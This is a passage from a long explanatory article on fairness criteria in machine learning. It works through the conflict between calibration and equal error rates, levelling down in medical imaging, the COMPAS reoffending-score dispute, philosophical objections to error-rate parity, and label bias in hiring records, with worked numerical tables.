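The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) later ran both methods on Adult and published figures for yes/no decisions. The original model was 85.3% accurate, with a gap of 12.8 percentage points between the true positive rates of men and women. The calibrated method cut the gap to 3.5 points, kept the calibration and lowered accuracy to 83.2%. The equalised-odds method left a negligible gap in either error rate and lowered accuracy by about three points. On this dataset, keeping calibration did not require a large loss of accuracy, but it left a difference in false positive rates.

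### Why calibration leaves a gap

Take 100 people to whom a calibrated score gives a probability of 0.3. Thirty of them are high earners, and each one's score is 0.7 too low, which makes a total of 21. The other 70 are low earners, and each one's score is 0.3 too high, which also makes 21. The two totals match at every probability p, because both equal the number of people × p × (1 − p). Adding them up over a whole group gives

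base rate × average false negative rate = (1 − base rate) × average false positive rate,

which rearranges to

average false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × average false negative rate.

Pleiss and colleagues adapted their proof of this result from earlier work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The result holds for any calibrated score, whatever model or data produced it.

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and both groups have an average false negative rate of 0.4. The average false positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4 = 0.17 for men and 0.1/0.9 × 0.4 = 0.04 for women. On average, the predicted chance of a high income is therefore almost four times as high for a low-earning man as for a low-earning woman. Pleiss and colleagues thought this might be tolerable for income, where it means overpaying some employees, but could be a serious problem in criminal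 justice.

The formula also shows why an imperfect model can equalise one of the two error rates across the groups but not both. A group's base rate and average false negative rate together determine its false positive rate. If both error rates were equal across the groups, the shared false positive rate would have to be both three sevenths and one ninth of the shared false negative rate. That is possible only if both rates are zero, which requires a perfect predictor.

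Pleiss and colleagues proved the same result for any two different weighted sums of the error rates, so changing the pair of conditions does not help. They also showed that a score that nearly meets all the conditions must have nearly zero error, but their bound is too loose for estimating how close to zero the error must be in practice.

Equalised odds avoids the conflict by giving up calibration. Suppose a correction raised the women's average false positive rate to the men's 0.17 and kept the false negative rate at 0.4. The women's average score would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.21, although only 10% of them are high earners. A recruiter who treated these scores as probabilities would expect about twice as many high-earning women as there are.

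### The same conflict in yes/no decisions

A recruiter who receives only a yes or a no cannot check calibration, but can check precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the matching identity for this case while studying reoffending scores:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate).

With a precision of 80%, a group has one false positive for every four true positives. The number of true positives depends on how many positives the group has, and the false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of negatives in the group. The table applies this to 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

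| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 300 | 100 |
| High earners who get a yes | 180 | 60 |
| Low earners who get a yes | 45 | 15 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 6.4% | 1.7% |

Equal opportunity holds here, and a yes is equally reliable for both sexes, but a low-earning man is almost four times as likely as a low-earning woman to get a yes. If precision and false negative rates are equal, only the base rate can vary in the formula, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The exception is when precision is 100%, because there are then no false positives.

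Equalised odds would have to make precision unequal instead. If both groups had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, 84% of the men predicted to be high earners would actually be high earners, compared with 57% of the women.

Equal precision is a different requirement from calibration. Chouldechova points out that a well-calibrated score can have different precision in each group above a given threshold, because the groups' scores may be spread differently above it. An auditor who knows that a score is calibrated still has to calculate its precision at the threshold being audited.

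### Equality by withholding information

Pleiss and colleagues assumed that the score for the worse-served group, women in the income experiment, was already as good as the available data allowed. Equalising false negative rates therefore requires making the men's score worse. The method does this by withholding information about some randomly chosen men, replacing each one's score with the men's base rate, 0.3. The scores stay calibrated because about 30% of any random selection of men are high earners.

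Suppose the average false negative rate starts at 0.3 for men and 0.4 for women. Giving every man a score of 0.3 would raise the men's rate to 0.7. The share of men to choose is therefore

(0.4 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.25.

Withholding information for a quarter of the men raises their average false negative rate to 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4, the same as the women's. It also raises their average false positive rate from 0.13 to 0.17. The women's stays at 0.04, so the false positive gap grows from 0.08 to 0.13.

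A calibrated score can have an average false negative rate of at most 0.7 for these men, so the method would fail if the women's rate were above 0.7. The researchers reached this kind of limit with false positives when they tried the method on reoffending scores.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, any calibrated solution with equal false negative rates has at least as many errors as theirs. Another algorithm that meets these conditions could distribute the errors differently among the men, but could not reduce their number.

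CDEI also tested the method on synthetic recruitment data, where it increased the gap in true positive rates between racial groups from 13.3 to 24.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 77.9%. One possible reason is that the method equalises average probabilities, while CDEI measured decisions. Equal average false negative rates do not guarantee equal opportunity once someone applies a threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, every man in the income example whose score becomes 0.3 gets a negative prediction, whatever his original score.

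CDEI also tried the method's setting for equalised odds on Adult. That setting withheld information from every woman, and the gap in error rates rose from 12.8 to 64.4 points. CDEI suspected that better results would need control over how the software weighted the two kinds of error, which the AIF360 version did not offer.

### When the false positive gap shrinks

In their discussion, Pleiss and colleagues write that seeking equality in one error rate will "necessarily increase disparity with respect to the other error". The claim fits the income data but is not true in general.

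Suppose group A has a base rate of 31% and an average false negative rate of 0.1, while group B has a base rate of 30% and an average false negative rate of 0.4. Their average false positive rates are 0.31/0.69 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4 = 0.17, a gap of about 0.13. Withholding information from group A until its false negative rate is also 0.4 raises its false positive rate to 0.18. The gap falls to about 0.01, and this remainder persists because the base rates still differ.

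Withholding information raises the false positive rate of the better-served group and leaves the other group's unchanged. The gap therefore grows if the better-served group already had the higher false positive rate, as men did in the income example, and can shrink if it had the lower one. The gap always shrinks when the better-served group has the lower base rate, because that group's false positive rate is then lower both before and after the correction.

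### The levelling-down objection

Pleiss and colleagues raised two objections to their own method. It achieves equality by making predictions strictly worse for one group, and it chooses at random which members of that group are affected. In the example above, a man with a 95% chance of a high income, based on his record, has a one in four chance of being shown to the recruiter as a 30% prospect.

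Some philosophers have long argued that reducing inequality is not desirable if it requires bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worse-off one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies this "leveling down objection" to fairness rules, citing Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp.

How strongly this objection counts against the income method depends on how much accuracy matters to the people concerned. The men's average score does not fall, since a calibrated score always averages to the base rate, but high-earning men lose and low-earning men gain. If men and women compete for a fixed number of jobs, less reliable information about men might even help some women. The objection is strongest in medicine, because a patient with a malignant lesion gains nothing when a model becomes worse at finding lesions in other people.

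### Evidence from medical imaging

Studies of medical images often measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Levelling down can close a gap in AUC or a gap in true positive rates, though the two gaps are different.

Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained ordinary classifiers and simulated quantum ones to recognise malignant skin lesions and fluid around the lungs. They compared AUC across three bands of skin type for the lesions and three age bands for the chest X-rays. Several of the models with the smallest gaps between bands lost too much accuracy to count as improvements. In the clearest case, a quantum network whose training discouraged it from encoding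 skin type, overall AUC on skin lesions fell from 0.737 to 0.695. Results varied by about 0.05 between runs, so chance could explain a drop of that size in a single model.

The study also gives a reason to expect such losses. Fluid around the lungs was present in 45.6% of the oldest patients and 28.5% of the youngest, so a model that learns to ignore age may lose real diagnostic information along with any unfair shortcut.

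Small gaps can also reflect a weak model. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares systems that write chest X-ray reports. Several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps between demographic groups but wrote much poorer reports overall.

The most direct evidence of levelling down comes from Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. One method, MCDP, adds a penalty for group differences during training. On about 10,000 images of skin lesions, with younger and older patients as the groups, it gave these results on scales of 0 to 100:

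| | Ordinary model | MCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds score (higher is fairer) | 86.8 | 99.5 |
| AUC, worse-served group | 84.7 | 80.3 |
| AUC, better-served group | 88.8 | 83.4 |

Judged only by its equalised-odds score, the model would look almost perfectly fair, although it had become worse for both age groups. MCDP also scored 99.6 for demographic parity. As the first section showed, when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both rules only if it flags healthy and sick patients at the same rate. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, as seems likely, the model's yes/no decisions were probably close to useless at the chosen threshold, even though its scores still ranked patients fairly well.

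The same method, MCDP, worked well on a second skin dataset, where the groups were people with lighter and darker skin. It raised the worse-served group's AUC from 88.4 to 90.5 and slightly improved the equalised-odds score. Across all seven datasets, which also included photographs of faces and birds, it made both groups worse off on four and both better off on two. Penalising group differences therefore often, but not always, results in levelling down.

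Measures of spread can also miss harm to the worst-served patients. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies across 15 findings on chest X-rays. The strategies differed clearly in AUC for the worst-served subgroup, where one of the image-editing methods came last, but did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied between subgroups (p = 0.32).

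These findings agree with earlier work. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites studies from 2022 onwards in which parity rules often reduced performance for every group. It adds that when a disease is rare, a model can satisfy equal opportunity trivially by making the same prediction for every patient. If it predicts that nobody has the disease, its true positive rate is zero in every group.

### Ways to avoid levelling down

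One safeguard is to require that no group be worse off than it would be without the fairness rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, and Tan and colleagues use a similar condition in their benchmark. Franco and colleagues accept a correction only if it narrows the gap and lowers overall AUC by no more than 0.02. This is a weaker condition, because one group could still do much worse while overall AUC stays within that limit.

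A baseline cannot fix the income method, however. If the women's score cannot improve, the method cannot have equal false negative rates and calibration without making predictions less accurate for men. A baseline only protects the men's accuracy, so the method must still give up equal false negative rates or calibration.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) instead looks for the fairest model among those that are Pareto efficient, meaning no other model does better for one group without doing worse for another. In its tests on three classification tasks, the usual fairness penalties produced models that were far from Pareto efficient. Choosing only among efficient models rules out losses to one group that benefit no other, but it may leave some inequality in place.

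Better predictions for the worse-served group avoid the dilemma. Pleiss and colleagues recommended collecting more data or more informative features for that group. In Tan and colleagues' tests, data augmentation, a routine technique that randomly alters the training images, improved or maintained accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets. On the 10,000 skin lesions, however, the AUC gap grew from 4.1 to 5.0 points because the better-served group gained more. *OxEnsemble* combines several models and sets out conditions under which this improves fairness, building on earlier findings that such combinations can help disadvantaged groups most.

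A recruiter who needs only decisions can meet equal opportunity more easily by keeping the calibrated scores and setting a lower threshold for women. This does not make any man's prediction less accurate.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can lead to decisions that satisfy equalised odds with one threshold for everyone. The earlier decisions had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. Suppose men get a score of 0.84 for a yes and 0.15 for a no, and women get 0.57 and 0.04. These scores are calibrated because they match the share of high earners among the people who receive them. A recruiter who accepts everyone above 0.5 then makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns the average errors of the probabilities themselves. But the scores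 contain much less detail than the originals, a yes is still less reliable for women, and reaching the shared error rates may require worse decisions for one group.

Another option is to satisfy competing fairness criteria approximately. Pleiss and colleagues advised practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates. Gultchin and colleagues object that this lets a developer pick a favourable criterion and ignore serious failures on the others. They trained models to reduce whichever difference between groups was larger, that in error rates or that in the reliability of yes or no predictions. On four datasets, including Adult, this often balanced the two kinds of fairness better at similar accuracy. They also show theoretically that, unless base rates are almost equal, a useful classifier can come close to satisfying both conditions only if it is already highly accurate for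 every group.

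## Reoffending scores: which error should be equal

In the scores that criminal courts use, the positive outcome is usually a new offence, so a positive prediction is bad for the person. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. In Broward County, Florida, courts used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The choice of positive outcome determines which of these defendants equal opportunity protects.

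### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

In 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American investigative news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of 7,214 Broward defendants with their records over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as the positive outcome and a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS calls medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending. "Reoffender" here means someone with a new arrest, although arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

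| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated higher risk | 1,369 of 1,901 | 505 of 966 |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 | 349 of 1,488 |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher risk. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black ones to be rated low risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew.

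Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that these error rates were the wrong test and that a rating should be equally reliable for each race (Corbett-Davies and Goel, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, 2018). COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the scores, and that people wrongly classified as future criminals see things very differently. Both sides could cite accurate figures because, by Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect tool cannot have the same precision and the same two error rates for both groups when their base rates differ.

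*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Recoding the same scores

ProPublica's coding treats reoffending as the positive outcome, so equal opportunity compares the shares of reoffenders who received a higher-risk rating. These true positive rates are 72.0% and 52.3%, and COMPAS fails by 19.7 percentage points. A higher-risk rating can lead to a defendant losing their freedom. Equalising the rates would protect people who go on to reoffend from a racial difference in their chance of receiving one, but it would not guarantee the same protection to people who don't reoffend.

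Hardt and colleagues meant equal opportunity to apply to people who reach the advantaged outcome, which here is staying free of arrest. If that outcome is coded as 1, a positive prediction is a low-risk rating. The true positive rate is then the share of non-reoffenders rated low-risk, which is 55.2% for Black defendants and 76.5% for white defendants. This 21.4-point gap equals the gap in ProPublica's false positive rates. Equal opportunity for people who will not reoffend therefore means equal *false positive* rates in ProPublica's terms.

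The two versions require different corrections. The next table shows three simple corrections, calculated from ProPublica's counts, that change some ratings at random. Separate thresholds on the full scores would discard less information.

| Correction | Black reoffenders rated higher risk | White reoffenders rated higher risk | Black non-reoffenders rated higher risk | White non-reoffenders rated higher risk |
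|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Lower 27% of Black defendants' higher-risk ratings | 52% | 52% | 33% | 23% |
| Raise 41% of white defendants' low-risk ratings | 72% | 72% | 45% | 55% |
| Lower 48% of Black defendants' higher-risk ratings | 38% | 52% | 23% | 23% |

Lowering 27% of the Black defendants' higher-risk ratings satisfies equal opportunity under ProPublica's coding but leaves a 9-point racial gap among non-reoffenders. Raising white defendants' ratings satisfies the same rule but helps no Black defendants, and more than half of white non-reoffenders get a higher-risk rating. Only the third correction gives non-reoffenders of both races the same chance of a low-risk rating. But COMPAS then misses 62% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones, so a court concerned with public safety might reject it. None of the three corrections satisfies equalised odds.

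### One name for two rules

Published work uses the name "equal opportunity" for both versions. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, applies "equality of opportunity" to equal false positive rates among people who did not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel also describe equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates. This fits their coding, since they code the bad outcome, such as default or a violent crime, as 1, but the formula in the 2016 paper equalises true positive rates.

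Gultchin and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean equal true positive rates. They trained their own models on the COMPAS data with reoffending as the target, so their version equalises error rates among defendants who reoffended. The gap in true positive rates between Black and white defendants was about 20 percentage points without a fairness constraint and 9.8 points with one. With the constraint, the gap in false positive rates was 5.4 points.

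The claim that a reoffending tool "satisfies equal opportunity" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which outcome is positive. The original figures are also easy to mix up. Gultchin and colleagues present 44.85% and 27.99% as the false positive rates of Black and white defendants, but 27.99% is the false negative rate of Black defendants.

### Why the calibrated correction was impossible

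Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise false positives on the COMPAS scores while keeping the scores calibrated. They chose this error because they wanted non-reoffenders of every race to be equally protected from high scores. As in the income experiment, they compared average probabilities and withheld information about the group with the lower average false positive rate, here white defendants.

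If the method withholds all the information it can, every white defendant gets the same score, the white base rate. The average false positive rate for white defendants then equals that base rate. No calibrated score can produce a higher rate, because any variation in a calibrated score carries some information about who will reoffend. If the Black defendants' average false positive rate is above the white base rate, the method cannot raise the white defendants' rate to match it.

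ProPublica's counts give a rough idea of the shortfall. Suppose each of the two ratings becomes a probability equal to the share of people with that rating who reoffended. Black defendants get 0.63 for a higher-risk rating and 0.35 for a low one, and white defendants get 0.59 and 0.29. The average false positive rate for Black defendants is

(805 × 0.63 + 990 × 0.35) / 1,795 = 0.48.

The rate for white defendants is 0.36. Withholding everything would raise it to 0.39, well short of the 0.48 for Black defendants. Correcting the mistake in ProPublica's dataset probably would not help. If the number of reoffenders in each group shrinks in proportion to the corrected overall rate, the rate for Black defendants falls to 0.39 and the maximum for white defendants falls to 0.31.

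Switching to the other version of equal opportunity, which equalises false negative rates, does not solve the problem. The average false negative rate is 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.55 for white defendants, so the method would now have to raise the rate for Black defendants by withholding information about them. Doing so can raise it only to 0.49, which is still below 0.55. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that, on these scores, calibration was incompatible with any constraint on error rates.

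The correction failed because the base rates were far apart and the scores were weak. ProPublica found that the ten-point score ranked two defendants correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was little information to withhold. Pleiss and colleagues could equalise both error rates on these scores only by giving up calibration.

A weaker condition than calibration might be easier to combine with equalised odds. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equalised odds in non-trivial cases.

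### Error rates depend on how risk is spread

These corrections are worth making only if unequal error rates are unfair, and Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that they are a poor test of fairness. In their model, a court should detain a defendant when

risk of a crime ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50% chance of reoffending. When the good and harm are the same for everyone, a single threshold treats equally risky people alike.

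Error rates can still differ. Suppose everyone in two groups of 1,000 has either a 20% or a 60% risk of reoffending, and the court detains those at 60%. Group A has 500 people at each level, while group B has 800 at 20% and 200 at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders detained | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 280 (43%) |
| Non-reoffenders detained | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

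The court applied the same standard to everyone, yet both error rates differ because a larger share of group A is at high risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court uses a double standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates also include everyone far from it.

Equal opportunity is open to this objection whichever outcome is coded as positive, because neither error rate is equal across the groups. Its only advantage over equalised odds here is that meeting one condition instead of two may require a smaller departure from the common threshold.

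Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example equalises only the false positive rate. They estimated each Broward defendant's risk of a new arrest for violence and assumed a threshold of 25%, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates was to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, but that would widen the gap and contradict its statement that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) The court would then detain white defendants whose risk did not justify it. It would also release some high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often come from their own communities.

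This argument is strong if the risk estimates are sound and errors harm everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention may do more harm to Black defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for them. But how much higher would depend on the harm, and there is no reason to expect that adjustment to equalise the error rates.

They also challenge the incentive argument of Hardt and colleagues, that requiring equal error rates pushes decision makers to collect better data on badly predicted groups. In Broward, the violence predictions were about equally good for both races, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black and 0.75 for white defendants, yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Making the predictions worse could even close the gap. When the researchers replaced more and more Black defendants' scores with averages, the false positive rates became equal at an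 AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance.

A one-sided rule is more vulnerable here than equalised odds. A score that poor would probably also miss many more Black reoffenders than white ones, so comparing both error rates would reveal the damage, while comparing only false positives would show an improvement.

Changes in policing can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors pursuing minor drug offences and so bringing many low-risk Black people into the courts. The courts release them, which increases the number of non-reoffenders but not of false positives. On ProPublica's figures, 1,637 extra arrests of this kind would lower the Black false positive rate to the white rate, provided that none of the new defendants reoffended and all had low scores. The true positive rate under ProPublica's coding would not change, so the extra arrests can distort only the version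 that protects non-reoffenders.

### Coins and counties

The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion with an example about coins. In a simple version, two rooms hold 20 people each, and every person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. In the first room, half the coins have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance. In the second room, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance.

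The base rate is 50% in both rooms, and no algorithm could predict better. But the expected true positive rate is 80% in the first room and 60% in the second, and the expected false positive rates are 20% and 40%. It's hard to see how the algorithm is unfair to anyone in the second room. Yet it violates equal opportunity as well as equalised odds, whichever side of the coin counts as positive, so requiring only one of the error rates to be equal doesn't avoid the problem.

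*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) argues, in reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that a risk score contains only what its designers chose to measure, whereas the mark on a coin contains everything anyone could know before the toss. If scores for one group cluster near the middle because the designers left out facts that matter for that group, its members have a complaint that nobody in the coin example has. Unequal error rates can be a sign of this problem, but they cannot prove it.

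*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes another counterexample, from the philosopher Fabian Beigang, about trials in two counties. Muslims are falsely convicted at a higher rate than Christians in one county and at a lower rate in the other. If equal error rates were a criterion of fairness, the same trial system would be biased against both religions. The example involves only false convictions, so it is as much an objection to requiring one equal error rate as to requiring two. It is less troubling for anyone who treats a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate each county.

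### Would a wrongly graded student prefer the other class?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates and says that similar arguments apply to false negatives. In Long's main example, a teacher grades two classes in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. The teacher's B grades are correct 80% of the time in both classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
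|---|---|---|
| B papers that get a B | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| A papers that get a B | 2 of 20 | 4 of 10 |

Filbert, a student in class 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that this happened to 40% of the A papers in his class and only 10% of those in class 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in class 1, because a B is equally likely to be wrong there. If no one has a reason to prefer the other group, no one has a complaint of unfairness between groups. Filbert can still complain that his own grade is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry calls these two kinds of complaint comparative and non-comparative.

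Long does not mention that the example satisfies equal opportunity if a B is the positive outcome, since 80% of B papers in each class get a B. If an A is the positive outcome, as most students would see it, the true positive rates are 90% in one class and 60% in the other, which violates equal opportunity. Long's argument therefore applies to the version of equal opportunity that protects people with the advantaged outcome.

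The argument also depends on why the rates differ. The 20% risk that Long cites is the chance that a B is wrong once the teacher has given it. Before grading, an A paper in class 2 was four times as likely to get a B as one in class 1. If that is because class 2 had more borderline A papers, and Filbert's would have got a B from this teacher in either class, then Long is right. But if the teacher read class 2's papers less generously, Filbert has good reason to prefer class 1. The counts in the table fit both explanations.

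Long also considers a county that gives money to people at high risk of arrest instead of jailing them. Equalising false positive rates would then make it harder for Black defendants to get the money than for equally risky white defendants. Equal opportunity only partly avoids this problem. If the programme is meant for people who would otherwise reoffend, equal opportunity compares true positive rates, and on the COMPAS figures the programme would reach 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones. Closing that gap would also favour white defendants, though it could do so by reaching more of the people the programme is meant to help.

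Long suspects that equal false positive rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If organisers know that 150 people are eligible for a trip but have room for only 120, each person should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. A court does not know who will reoffend, so it cannot run such a lottery among the people who won't, and can only act on its estimates of risk.

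Long writes that it is unclear why equality in one error rate should have priority over equality in the other. This objection applies only to one-sided rules, since equalised odds requires both. Defenders of equal opportunity usually reply that the two errors harm different people. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a false positive is bad for the offender and a false negative is good. That is a reason to care more about false positives in court, but Long would address it by raising the threshold for everyone.

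### What unequal error rates can reveal

Long proposes instead using calibrated scores, with thresholds that reflect the harm of each error. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a single cut-off would detain Black defendants at a lower risk of reoffending. COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score.

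*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that fairness does not require calibration, because people do not usually regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and algorithms should not face a different standard. Its position therefore allows, in principle, correcting unequal false positive rates after the model has made its predictions.

Calibration can also hide discrimination, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. An auditor who tested for equal opportunity, with repayment as the positive outcome, would see that these applicants get fewer loans, and would then have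 to find out whether the bank had ignored useful information.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends this kind of use in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that precision concerns what a decision maker should believe, while the balance between false positives and false negatives concerns what they should do. A difference in that balance between groups suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it. COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about three to two. Among white defendants it produced 349 and 461, a ratio of about three to four.

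An audit of equal opportunity alone is not enough for this comparison, which needs both kinds of error. The comparison is also open to the infra-marginality objection. In the earlier two-group example, the ratio of false positives to false negatives was two in group A and one half in group B, even though both groups had the same threshold. Hellman's claim still holds because she treats the imbalance as evidence, but that evidence is weak until someone has checked how risk is distributed.

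*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that error rates also change an applicant's incentive to earn a good outcome. If a decision responds to what people do, the reward for good conduct is the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants who were not rearrested were 27 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than those who were. The gap for white defendants was 29 points, so the incentives were almost equal even though both error rates differed widely between the groups. Changing 27% of Black defendants' higher-risk ratings to low-risk, which satisfied equal opportunity under ProPublica's coding, would reduce the gap for Black defendants to 20 points. The incentive argument therefore supports equalised odds better than either one-sided rule. It has limited force for COMPAS because the scores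 are assigned before anyone knows whether a defendant will reoffend.

McNamara gives another reason to look at both errors. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of 24 points, although their reoffending rates differed by only 12 points. McNamara uses the acceptance-rate identity from the first section to prove that equalised odds rules this out. If a tool is imperfect but better than chance, equalised odds requires its predictions to differ less between groups than the outcomes do. Equal opportunity sets no such limit, because the error rate it leaves unconstrained can widen the gap.

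Long accepts that a high false positive rate can matter because of its effects on a community. When a neighbourhood loses many harmless people to jail, each further detention may do more damage to families and jobs. Long would therefore raise the detention threshold for that community. But statistics about labels cannot measure this damage. For example, ProPublica's false positives all scored 5 or more, but a judge could still have released them. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues more generally that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely related to what happens to people.

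## Hiring records that mislabel qualified people

ProPublica's records counted arrests, which are an imperfect guide to who committed a crime. Hiring records can be even less reliable, because the label is often just an earlier assessor's opinion of the applicant. If assessors underrated one group, some of its qualified members appear in the records as unqualified, an error researchers call label bias. In hiring, the positive outcome is being qualified for the job, and a positive decision, such as an invitation to interview, is good for the applicant.

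Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that equal opportunity can withstand the mislabelling of qualified people, but equalised odds cannot. This holds even though equal opportunity relies on true positive rates, which depend on knowing who was truly qualified. Their result is the strongest argument for using equal opportunity, the weaker rule, on faulty data.

### Testing a perfect classifier against faulty records

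Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. Past assessors marked 30 of the qualified ones as unqualified, and which 30 had nothing to do with what was in their applications. The records therefore show 70 positives and 130 negatives. A perfect classifier, which accepts the 100 qualified applicants and nobody else, looks like this:

| | In truth | On the records |
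|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 100 of 100 | 70 of 70 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 0 of 100 | 30 of 130 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 23% |

If the advantaged group's records are accurate, the same classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for that group. It satisfies equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because the two groups' false positive rates appear to differ. To satisfy equalised odds on these records and still accept every qualified applicant, the employer would have to accept at least 23% of the advantaged group's unqualified applicants.

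Imperfect classifiers benefit too. If assessors overlook qualified people at random, the 70 recorded positives are a random sample of the 100 qualified people, so a classifier that accepts 80% of the sample accepts about 80% of all 100. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that this holds for any classifier and any population, even if the groups have different base rates.

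In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) reached the same conclusion for a firm that sets a score threshold for each group. When they trained decision rules for equal true positive rates on records with this error, the rules still had equal true positive rates on the true data. Rules trained for equal false positive rates or equalised odds did not meet those criteria on the true data.

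### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl's main result is about accuracy. Training normally minimises a model's errors on the records, and this still works with 30 people mislabelled. The records still label most of the applicants a perfect classifier would accept as qualified, so accepting them produces the fewest errors.

Now suppose that assessors mislabelled 60 of the 100. Accepting all the qualified applicants now produces 60 apparent errors, while rejecting them produces only 40. A model that can tell the groups apart will therefore learn to reject everyone in the disadvantaged group. If the advantaged group has 200 qualified and 200 unqualified applicants, all correctly labelled, the main options are:

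| Classifier | Errors on the records | Equal opportunity on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect for both groups | 60 | Satisfied |
| Perfect for the advantaged group, rejects all of the disadvantaged group | 40 | Violated |
| Rejects everyone | 240 | Satisfied |
| Accepts everyone | 360 | Satisfied |

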